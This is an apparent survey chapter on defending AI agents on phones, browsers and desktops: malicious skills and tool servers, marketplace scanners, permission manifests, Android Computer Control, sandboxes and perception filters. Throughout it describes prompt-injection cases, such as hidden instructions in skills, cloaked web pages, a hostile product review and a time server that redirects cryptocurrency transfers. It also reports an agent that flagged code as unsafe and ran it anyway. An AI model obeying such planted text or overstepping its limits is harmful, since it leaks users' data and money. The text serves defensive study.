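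Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* sets out two exemptions. Verified accessibility tools may act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. Screen readers qualify, but a general voice assistant does not, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. The other exemption covers fixed scripts written by a person, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". An app that reorders milk every Monday through a set sequence of taps could therefore be acceptable, but one in which a model chooses the taps would not.

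The distinction has some security value because a fixed script does not interpret what it reads, so hidden text cannot redirect it. But a script that taps a screen position can still hit the wrong button if the screen changes. The rule also does not make the remaining agents harder to deceive, and it has no effect on the action-rebinding app, which does not use the Accessibility API.

The rule covers only apps that Google Play distributes. When a third-party agent controls the phone from a computer, the store has no accessibility app to review, and software that a user installs from elsewhere does not pass through the store. Assistants built into the system can use privileged interfaces instead of the Accessibility API, so the rule affects competition as well as security.

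### Add-ons for agents

Agents have add-ons too, such as skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and often some scripts. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as reading files or searching the web, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024.

Suppose the grocery user adds a skill advertised as a coupon finder. The assistant follows the skill's text as instructions and runs its scripts with whatever access the assistant already has. Because the skill is both a program and a perception channel, a reviewer has to judge what its text might lead an agent to do as well as what its code does.

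*MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that a malicious skill can disguise password theft as setting up a login, or file copying as gathering context, because it runs while the agent is working on a task. Of the 703 malicious skills that the paper collected from public sources, 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, its only restriction on publishers was that they have a GitHub account at least a week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), which reported on an audit by the firm Koi Security. Within days, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards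 Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Later studies covered more of the market and used different methods. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for skills whose harmful behaviour they could confirm. Koc and colleagues collected ClawHub's automated verdicts. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had one model read each skill and an agent run nearly all of them.

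| Source | Skills examined | Basis of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | 2,857 on ClawHub | Koi Security's audit | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | Sandbox runs and manual review of suspicious skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | The marketplace's automated verdict | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |
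| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 in two marketplaces | Model-scored analysis of files and test runs | 206 malicious and 132 suspicious (5.4% together) |

Liu and colleagues made the strictest count of malicious skills. They first searched every skill for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys to see whether it would send them anywhere. The runs produced warning signs in 762 cases. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, all of which the registries removed. The true number was probably higher, because the team did not run skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

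Pandey and colleagues did not preselect skills in this way, but they used a broader definition of threat. About a third of the listings with any sign of threat were openly offered attack tools, which may pose no danger to the person installing them. The verdicts are also scores from a scanner sold or operated by a company affiliated with some of the researchers. A repeat scan reached the same verdict 84% of the time. The team also read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that had been judged benign and found no missed threats.

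Koi's much higher rate comes from an audit during a campaign in which a few accounts were uploading skills in bulk. Outside such campaigns, clearly malicious skills seem to be a small minority, but even a small share can reach many people. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads.

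Add-ons are more often flawed than malicious. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,899 tool servers that found security vulnerabilities in around 7%. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, such as a password left in the code, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table.

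### What marketplace scanning catches

After the February attacks, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, which also uses an AI model to analyse what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* warned at the time that the scans would not catch targeted prompt injection.

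By May 2026, the marketplace was combining three scanners. VirusTotal checked files and reputations, a static analyser searched for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assessed what a skill's instructions and declared capabilities might lead an agent to do. Koc and colleagues, who all work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, found that the scanners usually flagged different skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three.

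Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Of the skills ClawHub judged only suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. One suspicious skill, a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, did what it advertised but also accepted commands through poorly disclosed channels. An antivirus engine would have no reason to flag that, but an agent's owner might object to it.

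The study compares the scanners with ClawHub's verdict, which came from a language model that had seen their output, so these percentages are not detection rates. A marketplace that used only VirusTotal or only the static analyser would miss about 90% of what the other two scanners flag. One that used only SkillSpector, which flags nearly half of all skills, would miss about 30%.

Scanning also examines a skill at one moment, while an agent may use it weeks later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a security firm called AIR built a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill sent the agent to a web address for further instructions, and AIR changed what was at that address after the review. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces how this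 worked and notes that AIR sells security products, so the 26,000 figure deserves caution, though the weakness is clear. Daily rescans can detect a change to the skill's own files, but AIR did not need to change those files.

### Declared permissions for tool servers

A skill's author can list tools in a field that resembles an Android app's declared permissions, but the skill can still use tools that are not on the list. Listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable headers had a declaration, and 59% of those declarations left out some of what the skill's contents could do. Authors cannot use the field to declare access to passwords, which 13% of all the skills appeared to have.

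AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues designed for tool servers, comes closer to Android's approach. Each server has a manifest, a short file listing the capabilities it needs, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user approves the specific folders and network addresses it can use. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. Developers do not have to modify existing servers, and a language model can draft the manifest from the server's code.

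The team generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers for comment. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few replies, because 74% of the developers did not respond. The reported percentages correspond to 17 manifests that developers accepted, four that they rejected and four still under discussion. In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the generated manifests matched 28 of these exactly. Most of the differences were capabilities that the model had left out, which would stop a server from working properly but would not give it extra power.

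In the security tests, AgentBound stopped a fake maps server from sending requests to an attacker's address and a test server from reading the user's private keys. It also stopped an attack in which a server worked normally at first and then added an instruction for the agent to read a configuration file to its tool description. Because the limits apply every time the server runs, they can hold even when the server changes after review. AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond per operation on average.

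AgentBound could not stop an attack that used a server for telling the time. The server's description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address. The time server needed no forbidden access, because the agent would carry out the instruction through a different server that was allowed to make transfers. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, since a manifest limits what a server can access but not how the server's text can influence the agent's use of its other tools.

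### Vetting with an agent present

Perception-aware vetting would examine what an agent receives from an app and how the app behaves while the agent uses it. In one test, a reviewer could save each page's screenshot and accessibility tree and search them for content that people cannot see, such as very faint text or text behind the screen's rounded corners. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes attacks that put instructions in accessibility metadata, where they do not appear on the screen.

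Hidden text is not suspicious in itself, because screen readers rely on descriptions that sighted users never see. The reviewer would have to determine whether the text describes the interface or is meant to direct whoever reads it. Skill authors can also hide instructions in comments or invisible characters. Liu and colleagues searched for both, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers this kind of concealment.

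Websites are also hard to check because a server can show different pages to different visitors. It can identify a visitor by the browser's description of itself, the network address or whether the visitor runs the page's scripts. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how an attacker could use this to show agents a page that people never see. A reviewer would therefore have to visit the site the way an agent does, from an address that does not belong to a security company.

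The reviewer could test for action rebinding by having an agent carry out ordinary tasks in the app and recording when the agent takes each screenshot, when another app comes to the front and when each tap lands. Repeated switches to another app between the screenshot and the tap would be a warning sign, especially if they stopped when no agent was present. The test would need several agents, because an attacker may time the switches to suit one of them. It would also need a phone that appears to be real and unattended, in case the app checks for this before it acts.

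Pandey and colleagues describe Hulk, a 2014 system that tested 48,332 browser extensions by showing them web pages that adapted to whatever each extension was looking for. An agent could serve as similar bait in testing a phone app.

The closest existing tool for phones is *MobileProbe* (2026). It runs an agent through everyday tasks while a monitoring app tracks which page is open. When the agent reaches a chosen page, the monitoring app adds false text or a fake dialog, then removes it when the agent leaves. This tests whether a hostile page can fool the agent, not whether an app is hostile. Vetting could reuse much of this setup, with the monitoring app recording what the app being vetted does instead of adding content. Before MobileProbe can be used with a new app, someone still has to mark where outside content could plausibly appear.

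Vetting with an agent present is further along for skills. Pandey and colleagues have already tried it at scale, though their results also show its limits. Test runs flagged 44 skills as threats and file analysis flagged 303, with only 11 in common. Half of the skills appeared able to run system commands, but the researchers saw such commands in only about one run in twelve, because a single session uses few of a skill's functions. Most runs also had no comparison run without the skill, so the researchers could not be sure whether the skill or the agent had caused a given action. Koc and colleagues expect sandbox tests to give the most accurate picture of risk, but consider them expensive to run across a whole marketplace.

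Even a thorough test would cover only the agents and content available when it was run. A new model may react differently to the same app, and strangers keep adding text to shopping and messaging apps after the store has approved them.

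## Giving the agent a separate screen and workspace

Vetting can't catch every app that misbehaves only when an agent is using the phone, so the unfamiliar notes app may still be installed when the user asks for groceries. The phone can still keep that app away from the assistant with a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files, programs, screens and networks a process can reach. For an agent, this limits what it can perceive as well as what it can do. If the assistant's workspace contains only the grocery app, the assistant can't see a fake notice in the notes app that might mislead it or a bank balance that it might leak.

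The phone agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked shared the user's display with every other app. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), Google's early prototype, Project Astra, recorded the screen and sent taps through the accessibility interface. This tied up the phone while Astra worked, and an incoming call or alarm could disrupt the task. Google's replacement, Android Computer Control, gives the assistant its own display.

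### Android Computer Control step by step

The framework is for assistants that the phone's maker has preinstalled, according to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*. The assistant must hold ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, a privileged permission that ordinary apps cannot obtain.

To reorder the groceries, the assistant requests a session from Android and lists up to six apps to operate, in this case only the grocery app. Android then shows the user a consent dialog. On a Pixel 10 running a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found a matching setting called "Screen automation", with the choices "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow".

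Once the user agrees, Android creates a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory, and opens the grocery app there. The assistant takes screenshots of this display and sends it simulated taps, swipes and text. The observe, decide, act loop is the same as before, but it runs in the background while the user does something else.

A live view mirrors the hidden display, so the user can still watch or take over. The assistant can also hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Gemini stops just before checkout for this purpose.

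Two of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested appear not to be possible here. One altered a screenshot while it was in shared storage, and the other intercepted text on its way to the keyboard. The developer utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in March 2026, found that the assistant receives each screenshot directly through the session. Android can also insert text straight into the active field, with the on-screen keyboard hidden.

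A privileged Android process runs the core of the session, and the assistant has only a small set of permitted operations. *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, in the public code history of e Foundation's version of Android, records the change that moved the core there. This design comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a rule the agent applies to itself does, because a misled assistant still has to go through Android to launch an app or send a tap within the session.

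### Which apps can open on the hidden display

An agent's own list of approved apps does not stop action rebinding (a switch of apps just before a tap), because the list does not control where taps land. Computer Control can apply the list to the display itself.

Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a record of a change to Android's code, sets out three versions of this control:

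- With no policy switched on, any app can open on the display except the permission controller, the Android component that shows permission prompts.
- The relaxed policy admits the named target apps, plus any app that has no icon for the user to launch it.
- The strict policy admits only the named target apps.

All three exclude the permission controller, so a misdirected tap on the hidden display can't approve a permission prompt the way taps did in the action-rebinding tests. Under the strict policy, the notes app couldn't bring a shopping app onto the display unless the assistant had named it. Ramin's later change, *Update ComputerControl Activity policy*, made Android reject a request that names an app the assistant is not allowed to automate.

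Engineers can turn these policies on and off with software flags. The official documentation describes target apps but not the three policies, so readers cannot tell from it which policy a given phone applies.

The strict policy also protects less when a task needs several apps. If the user asks the assistant to copy a shopping list from the notes app into the grocery app, both are targets, so the notes app could, in principle, bring the grocery app forward at the wrong moment. Using a separate session for each app would avoid this, but the assistant would still carry the notes app's text into the grocery app's session.

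Sources differ on how many sessions can run at once. Android's documentation allows one active session at a time, with up to six apps used in sequence within it, while utzcoz found a limit of five simultaneous sessions in the code. In e Foundation's *Primitive enforcement of session limit*, the developer who added the limit of five wrote it as a fixed number and left a note to make it configurable. Five was most likely a provisional limit, and Google probably chose a stricter one for release, but neither the documentation nor the code history confirms this.

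Android also has to verify that the app it opens is the real one. Gemini can automate tasks in an app only if the app is on Google's list and carries the matching signing certificate from the Play Store, so a copy of the grocery app with the same name and icon would fail the check. In November 2026, Siddiqui found 114 apps on the list in the stable release of Android 17 QPR2, up from six when the feature began rolling out in March. A test version had 20 more. Microsoft Word and Outlook were listed, but Gemini could not yet automate tasks inside them.

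Not every assistant makes this check. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant, which has deep access to the phone's system. When they asked it to open WeChat or Gmail, it launched an imitation of the app instead.

### An overlay that only the agent could see

Doubao also works on a virtual display, and Zou and colleagues showed that a hidden display does not by itself keep out overlays. They installed a malicious app with overlay and accessibility permissions and asked Doubao to check recent Gmail messages. The app detected that Gmail had opened on the agent's display and drew a false notice there that the network was slow, with an instruction to press "Refresh". Doubao pressed it, and the app could then turn that tap into a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription.

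The notice never appeared on the user's own screen. An attack on a shared screen has one weakness that a background display removes: someone holding the phone might notice something odd. A live view helps only if the user is watching it. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reports text in a test version of Google's app that tells users to supervise Gemini closely, which is hard to reconcile with a feature meant to let them do something else.

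Computer Control may resist overlay attacks better than Doubao did. Android Open Source Project's *Recommended practices* explains that an app already placed on a display can always access that display, so the display's owner is responsible for admitting only trusted apps. Komsiyski's *Clean up the VDM default virtual display flags* records that Android stopped making the displays of its virtual devices public by default. An overlay from the notes app should therefore appear on the user's screen and not on the assistant's. The evidence is weaker for an app that also has accessibility access, as the one in the Doubao attack did, because neither document settles whether such an app could reach a Computer Control display.

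The separate display limits what leaves the phone as well as what the agent reads. According to the same text in Google's app, trained reviewers see screenshots from the automation if the user has left the "Keep Activity" setting on. If the display contains only the grocery app, those screenshots can't include a message that arrives during the task. They can still include the home address in the grocery app, because target apps run with the user's existing data.

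### Replacing the screen with function calls

With AppFunctions, the assistant doesn't use the app's screen at all. It would call the grocery app's reorder function with an order number and receive a structured result, so there would be no button for an overlay to imitate and no tap for another app to redirect. According to Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the app's developer is in control with AppFunctions, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

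utzcoz traced what happens when an assistant calls a function. Android confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be, then checks any restrictions set by an employer that manages the phone. It next checks whether the assistant has the general permission to run functions and access to this particular app, and whether the function is switched on. Only then does Android connect to the grocery app and pass on the request.

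Access depends on two records. One is a list of approved agents, each identified by its name and signing certificate. Android can update this list without a new release. The other record stores a decision for each pair of agent and app, so an assistant may have access to the grocery app but not the banking app. The user can grant or deny access for a pair, and the user's choice overrides an administrator's. A phone can also ship with some pairs already approved, and the assistant then has access unless someone denies it.

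Android logs every call in a database and keeps the history for seven days. Each entry records the agent, the app, the time and duration, and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule. It can also link to the conversation that led to the call. The fields that utzcoz lists do not include the function's name or arguments, so an investigator could learn that the assistant contacted the grocery app at 10:04 but would need another record to find out what it ordered.

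Function calls are also less visible than screen automation, since they run in the background with no live view. Their structured results can still contain text written by strangers. In McCullough's example, Gemini fetches cat pictures from Samsung Gallery, and the results are the user's own photos. But a function that searches products might return descriptions and reviews, which the assistant would read just as it does on a page.

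### Accounts, containers and virtual machines on computers

Agents on desktop computers often start with much more access than a phone app has. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that five widely used agents on developers' machines now do the work of an operating system, because they manage processes, files, network connections and memory for many tasks at once. These agents lack the protections operating systems acquired over five decades. Some rely on rules written into the prompt, such as an instruction not to open a certain folder, and these rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

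A simple remedy is to give the agent its own user account. The operating system then blocks it from opening any file the user has not shared, much as Android separates apps by giving each one its own ID. Microsoft built on this idea in a Windows 11 feature called agent workspace, which it began previewing in late 2025. The agent works under a separate account in its own desktop session, and the user grants it access to particular folders.

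A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but it still shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the agent also has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. The owner can save a clean copy of the virtual machine before the agent runs and restore it afterwards, which removes anything an attacker left there.

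Whether people use these protections depends heavily on the defaults. Nanobot, an open-source agent, can sandbox its tools only on Linux, and its developers leave the feature off by default so that it works the same way on Windows and macOS. On macOS, the command-line tool sandbox-exec can confine an agent's code, but someone has to write the rules for it.

A workspace also has to contain what the agent needs to do its job. An agent that reorders groceries through a browser in a virtual machine needs the user's login for the shop. If the user also signs in to email there because some receipts arrive that way, the agent can read every message and might leak it.

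### Containers that held too much

Two penetration tests show how a sandbox can offer little protection. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products.

One product read bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and proposed fixes. Anyone who could open a bug report could plant instructions in it. The testers hid theirs in a link with no visible text, so the project's owner saw a blank space while the assistant read the instructions. The attack worked only if the owner tagged the report for the assistant. The developers had treated that tag as consent to anything the assistant then did, but the owner could not meaningfully consent to text that the page did not show.

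The assistant could run only commands from an approved list. Some of these, including the text and file tools sed and find, can start other programs, and the testers used them to run their own code. They opened a connection from the container to a server they controlled. From inside the container, they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring did not raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

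The other product let customers build agents that ran Python code. When the testers asked for code to open an outside connection, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Because it kept files from earlier sessions, one customer might find another's data.

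In both cases the harm depended on what the container held and what it could connect to. Eykholt and colleagues recommend removing unneeded tools and secrets, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and treating all code an agent runs as untrusted. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and the tests are more than a year old. However, the team's review of OpenClaw's code in February 2026 found a similar gap. OpenClaw could run tools in containers, but by default its main session ran with the user's privileges and outside any sandbox. In theory, a planted instruction could therefore make OpenClaw rewrite its settings and switch off its defences.

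### Comparing agents with operating systems

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) ask which operating system protections carry over to agents. In their comparison, the language model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make of the kernel, and skills to programs. The model's context, meaning everything it can currently read, corresponds to memory.

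Treating the model as an untrusted user means that an agent's software should stay secure even when someone tricks the model, just as an operating system should stay secure when someone tricks its user.

The team tested this on four open-source agents. OpenClaw is the best known, IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritises security, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They tried 16 attacks, each up to three times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once. They ran every agent in a virtual machine and monitored kernel events to see what happened. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.

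| What the attacks attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's protected files, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send messages or fetch pages without restriction | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
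| Tamper with logs or audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference to attacks on protected files and secrets. All five of these attacks worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, while the other three agents stopped all or nearly all of them. The sandboxes did little to separate one user's information from another's. On all four agents, an attacker who could message the agent obtained a secret that another user had shared with it.

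Pirch and colleagues trace much of this to all four agents putting trusted and untrusted text into the same context, where the output of one tool stays while the agent uses the next. NemoClaw's container protected the agent's code, settings and credentials, but the model could still read what other users had told the agent. They propose giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs. The sandbox would then cover what the agent perceives as well as its files.

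These results come from default settings and one open model, Qwen3.5. When the team repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six of 12 worked on IronClaw, compared with seven for Qwen3.5, but only five of 16 worked on OpenClaw. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the attacks depends little on the choice of model. The IronClaw results fit that conclusion better than the OpenClaw results, where a more cautious model clearly helped. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better.

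### Aura's system agent and app agents

Zou and colleagues propose a more thorough separation for phones. They object that a single assistant, such as Doubao, can see any screen, tap anything and read text from anyone. Their design, Aura, divides the work between a system agent and app agents. The system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but it can't operate other companies' apps. The app agents carry out the steps, each in its own sandbox and with only the details its step requires. All messages between the agents pass through a privileged component called the Agent Kernel.

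In the grocery example, the system agent would ask the shop's app agent to repeat last week's order. The app agent would not learn what else the user had asked for that day, and the system agent would receive a structured quote instead of a screenshot.

Each agent has a digital identity card, signed by a central registry:

C_agent = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

Here DID_agent identifies the combination of developer, app and user, and K_pub is a public key that others use to check the agent's signatures. S_max is the widest set of permissions the agent may ever request. The registry joins these three items (‖) before signing them. Because S_max is part of the signed card, an app agent can't extend its own permissions. App agents also sign the information they send back, so the Agent Kernel can reject a price quote that did not come from the shop's agent.

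On MobileSafetyBench, a set of test tasks for phone agents, Aura completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, compared with roughly 75% for Doubao. Attacks on high-risk tasks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Aura, compared with about 40% against Doubao according to the paper's abstract and over 50% according to its introduction. The improvement is large either way, but the headline figures do not show how much of it came from separating the agents, because they compare complete systems and Aura also filters incoming text, tracks sensitive data and checks actions against the plan.

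For Aura to be adopted, app developers would have to supply agents, and someone would have to run the registry. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the companies behind large apps such as WeChat and Taobao resist outside agents, partly because an agent bypasses their advertising, but argue that app companies would cooperate if their apps could compete to fulfil users' requests. The Agent Kernel also has many jobs, including identity checks, text filtering and record-keeping, which makes it hard to keep small enough to test completely, as Anderson required.

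### A hostile review inside the grocery app

Suppose the grocery assistant runs under Computer Control with the strict policy and only the grocery app as a target. The notes app can't open on the assistant's display or bring another app forward there, and its ordinary overlays should stay on the user's screen. The bank app isn't on the assistant's display, so the assistant can't press "Confirm transfer" during the session, whatever text it reads.

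The grocery app still shows text from strangers. Last week's coffee is out of stock, so the assistant opens the page of a substitute. A reviewer there has posted a fake shop notice instructing assistants to choose the large gift pack and enter the customer's phone number in the delivery notes. The sandbox would not block the review, because it is on a genuine page of a permitted app. Aura's signatures would not expose it either, because they verify only that the text came from the shop's agent, not that the advice is honest.

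The sandbox limits the damage, but the review could still affect the basket, the delivery details and anything else the assistant can change in the grocery app. It could also get the assistant to reveal information it brought into the session, such as a door code the user mentioned earlier. Because Gemini stops before checkout, the user has a chance to notice an expensive gift pack, but may well overlook an extra line in the delivery notes.

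A narrower workspace would help in some cases. If the grocery app offered a reorder function that returned only product names and prices, the assistant would never see the review. But choosing a good substitute may require reading customer reviews, and a user who wants the ingredients from Lisa's email has to let the assistant see that email.

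## Limiting what the agent is shown

A sandbox determines which apps share the agent's workspace, but the agent still sees everything those apps display. In the grocery example, this includes the hostile review on the coffee page, the user's home address and months of old orders. A filter between the system and the model can pass on only what the task needs, which applies the principle of least privilege to what the agent sees as well as what it is permitted to do.

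### Recognizers for augmented reality

The idea of limiting what software can perceive is older than today's AI agents. Augmented-reality apps, which draw virtual objects over a view of the real world, used to request the whole camera feed. *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers* (Jana, Molnar and colleagues, 2013) showed how much private information this exposes. One of the paper's video frames contains the user's face, private drawings on a whiteboard and a medicine bottle whose label reveals a medical condition. A game that moves a character to match the player's body doesn't need any of these details.

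A recognizer is a trusted part of the operating system that takes in raw sensor data and passes on only the objects it detects. For example, a game can request access to the skeleton recognizer. If the user approves, the recognizer works out the player's pose from each camera frame, and the operating system sends the game the pose as structured data, without the frame itself.

The team reviewed 87 apps for Microsoft's Kinect, a camera for game consoles, to find out how many recognizers real apps would need. Four recognizers were enough for 89.65% of the apps reviewed. These covered the skeleton, hand positions, voice commands and "person texture", a blurred image of the player. No app needed continuous raw video.

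Users also have to understand what they are approving, so the team designed "privacy goggles", a preview of what the app would receive. In surveys of 462 people covering three recognizers, at least 80% correctly identified the main information each one revealed. Only 47% realised that an app with access to the skeleton could also track the player's hands.

Detection errors can cause leaks. If a face recognizer mistakes a poster for a face, the app receives that piece of the image. Jana and colleagues tested seven detectors from OpenCV, a widely used vision library, and each made false detections on at least one set of images. On pictures of objects, blurring the input cut the lower-body detector's false-positive rate from 19.5% to 4.6%, but raised the eye detector's from 35% to 83%.

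The team preferred a recognizer that misses real objects to one that reports objects that aren't there, because a miss affects only how well the app works, while a false detection affects privacy. This preference is riskier with an agent because the agent acts on what it receives. If a filter hides a notice that a substitute coffee is decaffeinated, the agent may buy the wrong product.

Kim, Goutam and colleagues later examined 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps and found that apps still had far more access to sensor data than they needed. They built Erebus, another framework for granting that access in smaller pieces.

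### Rules posted by objects and places

With recognizers, the user still has to decide what each app may see, and the right choice depends on the place. *World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing* (Roesner, Molnar and colleagues, 2014) instead attaches rules to objects and places. For example, a QR code, a Bluetooth signal or a sound could mark a locker room as a no-recording area. A trusted policy module on the user's smart glasses detects the rule and blocks or edits each camera frame before any app receives it. The user can override the rule, but apps cannot.

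This gives attackers a new target. A criminal could post a no-recording rule to switch off nearby cameras, and a prankster could remove a genuine rule. The team proposes a "passport", a digital certificate that combines a rule with a description of the object it applies to. An authority signs the passport after checking who owns the object. A car's passport might include its licence plate, so that the passport would not work on another car.

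Passports protect less well against removal, because the system normally allows recording when it finds no passport. This is the default since requiring every object in the world to grant permission would be impractical. The prototype left out the signatures because the team considered them well understood.

Roesner and colleagues tested the design in five settings, with one recording of each. A QR code on a bathroom door blocked exactly the right frames. A Bluetooth signal for the same room took effect 2.1 seconds early and lasted 7.8 seconds too long. When a bystander wore a QR code to opt out of appearing, the system started removing them 13.5 seconds late because the camera could not read the code from far down a hall. In an office building, a rule carried by the Wi-Fi signal wrongly blocked 417 of 2,823 frames and missed at least 171 that it should have blocked.

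A filter for a phone or browser agent avoids some of these problems because software can label its own parts exactly, so no camera has to recognise them. The filter still has to establish who wrote each label. The design also controls only whether an app receives data, and guarantees nothing about what happens to the data afterwards. Such a guarantee requires labels that follow the data after an agent has read it.

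### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

On the web, the natural unit to filter by is the origin, roughly a website's address. Browsers have long stopped one origin's scripts from reading another's data. An agent that reads one site and types into another bypasses this separation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's response, Agent Origin Sets.

For each task, the design keeps a set R of origins the agent may read and a smaller set W, within R, where it may also click and type. Data can move only from a site in R to a different site in W, so the number of possible cross-site flows is

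|W| × (|R| − 1).

Suppose the user is signed in to 40 sites and the agent can read and act on all of them. Data could then flow from any site to any other, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible routes. If the agent is limited to a recipe site, a nutrition site and the grocery shop, and may act only on the shop, there are 1 × 2 = 2 routes. These counts don't reflect how sensitive the data is. If one of the readable sites were the user's email, the single route from it to the shop could carry every message the agent had opened.

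When the planning model tries to visit a new origin, a gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gate doesn't receive web content, so text on a page cannot give it instructions directly. For navigation, the check is a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vets the agent's actions. A fixed rule also limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

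The sets also apply within a page. Many adverts appear in an iframe, a frame that displays content from another site. If that site is not in the readable set, Chrome hides the frame from the model but still shows it to the user.

In December 2025, Parker wrote that Chrome had initially implemented a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. That version has no read-only category, so the agent can act on any site the gate admits. Even if the agent read no sites except the admitted ones, the three sites in the example would allow 3 × 2 = 6 flows instead of two.

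Later sources do not establish whether this has changed. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and stops a compromised agent from acting on unrelated sites where the user is signed in. The article does not distinguish between reading and acting. A source file from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows that developers can turn gating of navigation between sites on or off, but not which setting users have. The two-flow figure therefore describes the full design, and Chrome may still be enforcing the simpler one.

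Origins are also too coarse to keep out the hostile coffee review. The review comes from the shop's own site, so any set of origins that lets the agent read the product page also lets it read the review.

### Hiding parts of a web page

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, filter at a finer level. Their system, AC4A, attaches permissions to the information a page contains and hides any part the agent has no permission for. A permission pairs a resource with an action, for example:

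Year(2026)::Month(June), read

A configuration file links parts of the page to the resources they display. When the page loads or changes, AC4A works out which permission each linked part requires and subtracts the permissions the agent holds. If any required permission remains, AC4A covers that part with a solid box. An agent with only read permission for June could therefore read June in the calendar but not July. It also could not add an event in June, because that requires the "create" action.

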